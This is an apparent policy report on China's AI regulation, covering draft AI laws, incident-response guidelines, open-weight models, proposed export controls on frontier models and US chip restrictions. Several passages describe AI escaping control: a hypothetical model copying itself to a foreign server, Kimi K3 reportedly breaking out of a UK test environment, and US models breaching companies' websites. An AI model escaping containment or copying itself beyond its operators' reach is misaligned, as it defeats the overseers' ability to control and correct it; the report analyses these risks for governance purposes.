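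When the State Council dropped the bill in 2025, Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law argued in the newspaper Legal Daily that the government had not lost interest. She said that bills often leave the annual plans and come back, as the Company Law revision did before it passed, and that the new wording allowed for a main AI law alongside laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors (summarised in Geopolitechs, 2025). She had led one of the scholars' draft laws, so she had a stake in this reading, but the 2026 plan partly supports it. According to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council now wants both "comprehensive legislation" and better laws on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains.

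The AI bill has not returned to the State Council's legislative plan. The 2026 plan names 14 bills to submit and 28 more in preparation, and none is about AI. The legislature's own 2026 plan lists AI in the same clause as taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. Under that clause, the departments concerned are to research and draft legislation promptly, and the legislature will take up the results "as circumstances allow".

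Officials have promised faster legislative research several times since. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, did so in March, and her deputy Wu Zeng repeated the promise at a press conference in May. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper. Nobody has announced a text, a deadline or a ministry in charge of drafting. The next annual plans should come out in spring 2027 if the government keeps to its usual timetable, and a bill listed there with a named drafter would be the first firm sign of progress.

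### The scholars' drafts

Legal scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official status. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) led the first, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) provides in English. Zhang Linghan's group followed in 2024, and a group at Nanjing University published a third draft on 9 April 2026. In mid-October, AI Safety in China reported on further expert drafts.

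| | CASS | China University of Political Science and Law | Nanjing University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Permits for activities on a "negative list" | Rules graded by risk | A short basic law, with details left to later rules |
| Advanced models | Extra duties for foundation models, including reports on social responsibility | Stricter governance of advanced systems | Capabilities that may cause systemic risk count as high-risk |
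| Responsibility | A new National AI Office | Liability for developers, providers and users in listed situations | Separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users |

If a company trains a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in software and lets only its own engineers use it, the company has no obligations to the CAC under the filing rules for chatbots. The CASS draft could change that because its permits apply to certain development activities, as Webster (2023) explains in *Forum*. Whether this company needed a permit would depend on what the government put on the negative list. The draft also calls for human control and for reports from the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Such reports are much weaker than audits because companies write them about themselves. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised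 the translation, wrote in the same forum that the draft took a flexible approach while including measures against frontier risks.

The Nanjing draft is less clear about this company. According to AI Safety in China, its list of high-risk activities includes those that affect life, safety or major property, and uses in courts, hiring, finance and healthcare. It also covers AI with capabilities for "social mobilization", automated decisions or "cross-border diffusion" that may trigger systemic risk. An official could probably fit a hacking model into one of these categories, but the list does not mention hacking or weapons. The draft also bans using AI for terrorism or to harm national security, but this rule applies to the person who misuses a model and does not specify what the developer should have tested beforehand.

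This vagueness is partly deliberate. The Nanjing draft runs to 13 pages, against about 30 for each of the other two, because its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a basic law and three separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. If the legislature passed only the basic law, most of the duties that matter for frontier models would still be missing. The draft does address the state's own use of AI, and it prohibits large-scale surveillance, though only when it is "unlawful".

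*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang and Yang, sets out situations in which developers, providers or users would be liable for the misuse of AI. It would also let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which would please developers.

Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the first two drafts, have since written an article in *Science* about open-source models with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they praise China's current rules for exempting research and the open release of models. But they accept that misuse of open models could cause "extreme risks", recommend more caution with frontier models, and urge Chinese developers to offer better evidence of their safety measures. The position is notable because Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open models, though the article does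 not commit either company to anything.

The National AI Office proposed in the CASS draft would be the largest institutional change. It is meant to keep regulation from being split between agencies. The office could also judge how dangerous frontier models are, a job that no Chinese agency has now. It would take powers from the CAC and the industry ministry, which may help explain why three years of discussion have produced no bill.

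### What the Cybersecurity Law supplies

Meanwhile, the legislature added an article on AI, Article 20, to the existing Cybersecurity Law. It passed the amendment on 28 October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state is to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity. AI Safety in China points out that the article sits in a chapter on what the state supports and promotes, and concludes that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The article also does not address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

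The rest of the law has penalties, and the 2023 measures on generative AI refer officials to them. The amendment raised the highest fine for a company to 10 million yuan, for security failures with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A chatbot company could be fined for neglecting its existing duties to secure its network, but not under Article 20, which places no duties on it.

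Officials can punish AI companies without a general law. In June 2025 the Shanghai office of the CAC announced action against three companies that had been ordered to take down their public generative AI services but had put them back online without approval or adequate safeguards. The office summoned the companies, ordered them to fix the faults and opened formal investigations. Geopolitechs calls this the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator penalising domestic AI companies under the generative AI measures. The violations in the campaign included a public website that cloned a user's voice without consent and another that let users generate guides to exposing people's private details.

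### What happens in an AI emergency

Zhang and colleagues, who want to make safety policies mandatory, note that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI as a danger alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The list is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it covers what officials should watch for, and an AI incident could merit attention while doing much less harm than an earthquake.

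The Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in voluntary guidelines from September 2025. AI Safety in China describes three types of incident in the guidelines: harmful content, data problems and cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, taken from a general cybersecurity standard, so the three types may be broader groups of those ten.

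Imagine that an attacker secretly alters a medical chatbot so that it reveals other patients' conversations. A company that followed the guidelines would handle it like this:

1. Preparation: the company already has a response team, a procedure for alerting managers, regular drills and an up-to-date library of tests.
2. Early warning: software that watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time notices patients' names in the answers and a change in the model itself.
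3. Grading: the team considers how important the service and its data are, how much business the company has lost and how much harm society has suffered. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of level 2, "major". Level 1, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Levels 3 and 4 are for lesser incidents.
4. Response: the team activates its plan, suspends the chatbot, repairs or retrains the model, and reports to the regulators, generally within the CAC's four-hour limit.
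5. Recovery: the company investigates the cause, shares what it has learned and revises its manuals.

These procedures are sound, and practising them would help a developer cope with almost any incident, but they are much less suited to frontier risks. The guidelines mention AI that shares hacking techniques as an example of harmful content, but AI Safety in China finds nothing in them on other dangerous misuse or on loss of control.

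Now suppose that the company's next model, still in testing, escapes its isolated environment and copies itself to a rented server abroad. The guidelines are written for service providers, and this model has no users yet. If the team used them anyway, all three factors would suggest a low level, because no customer has lost data, the business has lost nothing and the public has not noticed. That grade would be misleading, because the company no longer controls the model. Suspending the service would not help, because the copy abroad does not depend on it. The team would need to find the copy, cut off its access to money and computing power, and warn the server's owner.

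A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it has a similar problem, because the grades measure harm that has already occurred. California's law comes somewhat closer to covering this case, since it requires large frontier developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", even if no one has been hurt yet. TC260 could add a similar trigger to its guidelines without waiting for a general law, but the guidelines would still be voluntary.

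### One law or many narrow rules

Zhou Hui makes the fullest case for a single law in an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025. He says the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations is badly coordinated, weakly implemented and unclear about who has authority. A few months later, three bodies issued separate warnings about the OpenClaw agent, which fits his description. He also thinks a law would give China more influence over global rules.

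Quan Heng, who heads the Party committee at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies to the legislature made a similar argument when they proposed an AI law in March 2025. They argued that the data and privacy laws each regulate a single element of AI, while local rules rank too low to govern products used across the country. Their proposal has four risk classes (prohibited, high-risk, transparency risk and low-risk), which closely resemble those of the EU's AI Act. A single law could also benefit companies by replacing overlapping duties, and the *Science* paper suggests a consolidated law partly for that reason.

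Zhou's boldest proposal is that, after a comprehensive law has passed, the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would go well beyond the chatbot rules, which let officials suspend a service but not a training run. The conditions would be hard to write. Officials would act too late if they first had to prove that a model was about to cause a catastrophe, but if suspicion were enough, they could use the power against any company they disliked.

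Opponents say a general law would be too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that such a law was "not advisable" and that "conditions are not ripe". The justice ministry is keeping both options open. At the press conference where Wu Zeng promised research on comprehensive AI legislation, she also praised small, fast laws with a narrow focus. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a global problem and had to balance regulation with support for the industry. Even Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law now.

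The narrow approach has been faster. The CAC published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The general law has not reached a first official draft in more than three years. But officials have written narrow rules mainly for products the public can see, such as chatbots, companions and agents. The lack of a general law is a poor excuse for having no rule on dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, because officials could have written a short one at any time since 2023.

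Some powers need a higher authority than the CAC. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through its own measures, so permits like those in the CASS draft would need a law or an act of the State Council. Geopolitechs describes anything like the EU's AI Act as unlikely in China, and predicts something between a full AI law and the current patchwork of rules.

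A State Council regulation limited to the few developers closest to the frontier would be one such form, and probably the most useful for severe risks. It could require permits, cover internal tests and settle which ministry is in charge, and the State Council could revise it without going back to the legislature. It would leave broader questions, such as who compensates people harmed by an AI system, for a later law. None of the 24 regulations that the State Council planned to write or revise in 2026 is such a regulation. The closest is a revision of the general rules for internet information services, which the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security are drafting.

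## Open-weight models and the export controls proposed in October 2026

Even a general AI law would depend on officials being able to order a company to act. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor the government controls the copies. This problem is larger for China than for the United States because the leading Chinese developers publish weights far more often. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring an export licence to transfer some advanced models abroad.

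### How published weights escape the checks

If someone asks a hosted chatbot for help breaking into a power company's network, the developer can close the account, and the CAC can order the developer to suspend the service. Neither step stops someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model on a rented server without filters or logs. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The CAC can tell Chinese websites to remove the file, but it cannot remove copies abroad.

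In October, the US security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). DeepSeek could have cut the hackers off if they used its own service, but not if they ran their own copy of the model.

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to accept this risk. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that they use open models to win market share and hope to later earn money from cloud and support services. It counted four Chinese models among the five best open-weight models in August. ChinaTalk (2026) adds that openness has brought Chinese developers trust and worldwide adoption, at some cost in revenue. They still withhold a good deal, including their training data and training code.

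### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. The 东方财富网 column *从1.6万亿到5万亿* lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. The full model is too large for a hacker to run on a laptop, but they could rent enough computing power to run it.

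Ding and Anderson note that when K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in the summer, it did not try to breach other companies' websites, unlike US models in some of the year's incidents. The British test gives reason to worry about how K3 behaves as an agent, but it is not a Chinese equivalent of the attack on Hugging Face. It also provides evidence about whether a model stays within the limits its operator sets, which most foreign tests of Chinese models do not. The US centre CAISI and Barry's cyber comparison mainly measured how far Chinese models trail American ones.

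Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It had security partners review the model, and it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights in August. Security researchers do much the same when they find a flaw in a program, telling the maker first and publishing the details once there has been time to fix it.

The analogy is imperfect because a researcher usually publishes one flaw, while Z.ai published a tool for finding more. The organisations it warned could fix the flaws the reviews had found, but anyone can now use GLM-5.3 to look for others. The delay was still worthwhile because it gave defenders a head start, and no Chinese rule appears to have required the delay.

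Other developers became more careful in the autumn. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

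Withholding the weights is a stronger precaution than suppressing a skill, because retraining may bring the skill back. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for access.

Ding and Anderson link the changes to the October proposal. That may be true of the autumn releases, but Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 came two months before the proposal. The company could still have expected stricter rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that officials had been meeting behind closed doors with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) since June.

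### From closed meetings to Announcement 48

The commerce ministry led those meetings, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* cites an August Financial Times report that officials were also asking companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from producing advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The draft that followed was milder and provides for easier licences when a Chinese company has its chips made abroad.

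On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Companies may not export anything in the catalogue's first part, and they need a licence to export anything in the much longer second part, as CSET explains in the preface to its translation. In recent years officials had used the catalogue mainly for fields in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. They added algorithms in 2020, when the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US business.

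Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries want to ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. They would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The following table groups the AI entries summarised in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by Akin, another law firm.

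| Subject | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI that writes malicious code, adapts it and evades detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that finds vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models offered as a service after training on "important data"; core technology of frontier models |
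| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
| Detecting fakes | Systems at least 95% accurate that address risks from sending Chinese network data abroad | Detectors at least 98% accurate; advanced methods of hiding data in images and video |
| Voice and language | None | Voice recognition of individuals; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
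| Chips and clusters | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips; ways of running more than 10,000 AI chips together |

Finding a flaw can help a security company repair it or an attacker exploit it, so under the cyber row the ministries would license tools that find flaws and ban tools that produce adaptable attack programs. This division is sensible, but a developer with a good general model may have trouble deciding which category it belongs in, because the same model can often do both, depending on its instructions and tools.

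Akin's list has no separate entry for AI that copies itself to other computers, although Chinese researchers test for this danger. The nearest entry covers malicious code that changes to avoid detection, but an agent can copy its own weights to a rented server without writing malicious code. The list also has no entry for AI that helps with biological weapons. The ministries would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but that entry, in the biomedical part, applies to laboratory methods.

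### What makes a model "frontier"

Chinese rules contain no general definition of a frontier model, but the ministries have drafted one for exports. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that measure computing effort.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
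- Its abilities are at a "global leading level", meaning that it ranks in the world's top ten.

"Core technology" covers the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A company that kept the finished model in China but sent its training methods to a foreign partner would still need a licence.

The computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from the United States, where President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI and California uses it in its current law. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

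The ranking test is much less predictable. The ministries would accept public evaluations by major testing organisations and industrial platforms, but they name no particular ranking. A model could need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, training efficiency or even safety. Rankings also change every few weeks, and Akin reports that a model's rank at the time of export counts. A model ranked tenth might need a licence in October but not in December, after three rivals had overtaken it, even though its abilities had not changed.

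### How the data rules fit in

The ministries would also control models trained on "core data" or "important data". Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the controls would apply even if the data stays in China. A company that trains a model on detailed maps of the power grid and sends only the weights to a foreign customer may still need a licence.

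There are two exceptions for important data. The first applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and three other conditions are met: it did not substantially improve core research in its field, the company took the necessary safety measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. The extra conditions are needed because 0.1% can be a lot. In a training set of 30 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), it would be 30 billion tokens, or about 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

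Press accounts differ on whether a frontier model would need a licence only if it was trained on important data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says a model would need one if it was trained on important data and either had 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the top ten. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, says either size or leading ability would be enough.

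The lawyers at Jincheng Tongda & Neal support the second version. They treat the data entries and the frontier entry as separate, and warn that the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the other entries. ChinaTalk also treats any one of the three frontier conditions as sufficient. The difference matters because, if the conditions applied only together, a developer could avoid the licence for a model of any size by training it only on public text.

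### Kimi K3 against the thresholds

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it clearly meets the size condition. Under the lawyers' reading, meeting that condition is enough, regardless of the data Moonshot used or K3's place in the rankings. ChinaTalk names three other Chinese models above the size threshold: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

K3 does not meet the computing condition, and its design helps explain why. Many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The parameters in that part are the active ones. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing effort:

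training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per active parameter to process each token and about four more to correct the model during training. If a model of K3's size had 50 billion active parameters, a figure chosen for illustration, each token would take 300 billion operations, and the model would reach 10^26 FLOP only after about 330 trillion tokens. Training on 30 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold.

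| Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | About 330 trillion |
| 95 billion | About 175 trillion |
| 2 trillion | About 8 trillion |

The middle row fits one of the Qwen models. Its full name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, suggests 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active. The last row describes a model that uses all its parameters for every token. For such a model the two thresholds are fairly close together, since 8 trillion tokens is a modest amount of training data today. For a mixture-of-experts model, the size test applies long before the computing test. Chinese developers favour this design partly because US controls limit their supply of chips, so the 10^26 threshold alone would not have covered any frontier Chinese model.

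Counting parameters has its own weaknesses. A developer can stay under the 2-trillion threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion, as ChinaTalk points out, and parameter count is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Barry's comparison of cyber skills, but it falls below the threshold because none of Z.ai's models had passed 2 trillion parameters by late October. It could still have needed a licence because of a top-ten ranking or the entry on finding vulnerabilities. The threshold will also cover more models over time if the ministries leave it unchanged. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

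K3's size makes little difference to the weights that Moonshot has already published, because the commerce ministry says the controls would not cover AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would cover Moonshot's unpublished training code and methods, and the weights of a successor until their release.

### Exports that would need a licence

Companies can offer a model abroad in several ways, which the ministries would treat differently. The commerce ministry considers whether restricted technology leaves China, not whether foreigners use it.

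| What the company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, an app, a website or an online service | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or other devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

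Under the proposed controls, a Chinese developer with a new 3-trillion-parameter model would need no export licence to answer a German carmaker's questions from its servers in China. If the carmaker wanted to run the model on its own computers to keep its designs in-house, the developer would have to apply for an ordinary licence. But if the developer published the weights for everyone, it would get an automatic licence, and the carmaker could download the model like anybody else.

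A developer would thus need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one known customer under a contract, while a release to the whole world would go through almost at once. If the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, the public release should face the stricter process, because the developer cannot check who receives the weights or forbid them to pass the weights on, as it could with a customer such as a carmaker.

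The ministry says its reason is to support open-source AI, and that with automatic licences companies can essentially export as soon as they report. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the same account in English. The ministry's explanation does not make an automatic licence depend on a safety test.

The bans are formally stricter, since the ministry offers automatic licences only for restricted technologies. A developer that published an AI tool for attacking power grids would presumably be making a banned export. But Akin reports that the public-domain exemption applies to every AI entry, so once such a tool was online, the controls would no longer stop other people from passing it on. The exemption is realistic, because officials cannot recall a published tool, but it means that the ban can work only by preventing publication.

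The ministry has not defined a "lightweight" model in detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the label. A compressed model on a phone is unlikely to do everything the original can, but it may keep a dangerous capability.

### The registration already in force

The thresholds and licences are only proposals, but since 16 October companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies on the commerce ministry's website beforehand. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete, such as a contract under which a developer still owed a customer updated weights.

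A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The company reports the exporter, recipient, destination, use and expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list.

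ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. The form also has a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. This seems likely given a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. According to that account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. State media had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, but six days is still short for a new procedure.

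In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The deal was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Under the revised catalogue's rule on foreign control, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the ministries distinguish between licensing a technology and transferring it, but do not explain how they would treat an exclusive, permanent licence.

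The comment period ended on 15 November, and little is publicly known about what companies wrote. The commerce ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry groups and the main companies beforehand, so large changes seem unlikely. Two days after the deadline, Ding and Anderson still described the catalogue as a draft. Akin says the scope of the registration duty is also unsettled, so exporters must comply with a binding rule whose limits they don't fully know.

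### Safety, strategy or paperwork

The commerce ministry presents the proposal as a safety measure. It wants to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, and it warns that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI to attack critical systems. It also refers to "inherent and derivative risks", using terms from TC260's safety framework. The bans on AI for cyberattacks and on techniques for altering pathogens fit this explanation well, since both concern harm that could spread across borders.

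Safety does not explain most of the other AI entries well. A method for connecting 10,000 AI chips is valuable, but not dangerous in the way an attack program is. The top-ten test and the ministry's plan to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced both depend on how successful a technology is, not how dangerous. An old hacking tool may become less dangerous as defences improve, but a method for making a pathogen more infectious stays dangerous as it ages. If safety were the main concern, the ministry would also have little reason to let foreign users reach the same models through an API without any export check.

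The wish to keep strategic technology at home explains more of the list. ChinaTalk thinks the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory and clusters are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. According to The Straits Times, the ministries would license the design of AI chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller. The rule on foreign control would keep companies like Manus under Chinese control. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries in which China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the controls as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. In June, the US government had also tried to keep advanced AI from foreigners by asking Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, though it later lifted the restriction.

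Chinese leaders may not see safety and strategy as separate aims. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it strategically valuable. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, thinks Beijing wants tighter export controls because it increasingly views its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets.

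For open-weight models, however, the proposal currently amounts mostly to paperwork. The ministry says companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their releases within days. For a large developer, the proposal means a form and perhaps a short delay. A small developer may find it harder to work out whether it has a top-ten model in some category.

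The evidence suggests that the proposed controls are mainly meant to keep valuable know-how in China, though they include a few real safety bans and give open source an easy route. The ministry could change this without revising the catalogue again, because it would receive notice of each major release and could make automatic licences harder to get. If it refused or long delayed a licence for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities, that would be good evidence that it had begun to use the system for safety. So far, the Chinese developers' own caution since the summer has limited the spread of such abilities more than any licence has.

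### Whether the strongest open models need stricter rules

A bolder idea discussed at the closed meetings in the summer would make the rules stricter as models became more capable. Basic models would need only light registration, and the most capable ones would stay in China. Gradient Flow traces the reported options to the meetings and to an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars. The October draft sets thresholds, but it still lets developers publish the weights of models above them with an automatic licence.

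The case for stricter rules on the largest models is that publishing a model can't be undone, so it makes sense to require more evidence beforehand. The rules would affect only a few models. Most companies that build on Chinese models don't need the largest one, and students and small firms could still download the others.

There are serious arguments against China holding back its best open-weight models. Four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August, and developers in other countries chose them partly because nobody could take them away. Gradient Flow already advises companies that rely on Chinese models to have a backup provider. If China held back its best models, it could lose some of these users to open models from elsewhere, and the dangerous abilities might spread anyway. Defenders would also lose access to useful tools. A hospital's security team, for example, can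 use an open model to look for flaws in its network without sending the details to a foreign company.

These objections are strongest when comparable open models are already available. They are much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of every other open one, because its release would give attackers something new. It therefore makes sense for a stricter rule to apply only when tests show that a model is far more capable than those people can already download. Parameter count is a poor substitute for such tests, as GLM-5.3 shows.

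The commerce ministry could add such a rule to its draft fairly easily. The rule could require developers seeking an automatic licence for a frontier model to first submit test results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, including tests run after attempts to retrain the model for harm. The licence would still be automatic if the results were good. Otherwise, the developer could offer the model through an API while it worked on the problem, or give security companies early access, as Z.ai did. The ministry lacks the specialists to judge the tests itself, so it would need help from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory.

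An export rule would still not cover a developer that gives a dangerous model to a customer inside China, because no technology would cross the border. This gap hardly matters for open-weight models, since Chinese and foreign users can download them at the same moment, but it does matter for closed models. Those would have to be checked under domestic rules, which don't yet require tests for these dangers.

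## Talks with the United States, chip controls and China's own international bodies

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, four years before China proposed export licences for its own AI technology. The chip rules now come up in almost every discussion of AI safety between the two governments. Chinese developers blame the rules for weak testing, and TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI. The US Treasury, which leads the American side of the safety talks, also directed the latest chip rule.

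### What Chinese developers may buy or rent

Chinese companies can legally buy some American AI chips. US officials normally refused exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips until January, when they began considering them case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The seller must show that American customers have enough chips, and it may ship no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, still face a presumption of denial.

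China also limits these imports, so part of the shortage is its own choice. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, because Beijing wants companies to use domestic chips.

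The legal supply has since shrunk. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in one quarter, then said on 17 November, in the following quarter, that it no longer shipped them there. Nvidia gave no reason.

Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad. In May the US government confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates such remote access could supply a quarter of China's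 AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

An interim rule announced on 16 November targets this practice. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) finds that it applies to data centres anywhere that serve companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, which include China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in those countries, but the Vanguard article follows the rule's wording more closely. A data centre needs a licence if it will give companies based in those countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of computing capability. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

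A cluster of 750 H100 chips would need roughly two years to repeat the largest Chinese training runs, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 operations. This estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and that a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that. A company could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would help it answer users' questions but would be of little use for a single large training run. The rule should therefore hurt frontier training most, if officials can identify the real customers.

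### Whether the shortage draws effort from safety

People at Chinese laboratories told visitors to the July conference in Shanghai that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Graylin and colleagues report that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips at overseas partners, and that adapting models to Chinese chips took engineers a lot of time. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim needs confirmation, but it fits what the visitors heard.

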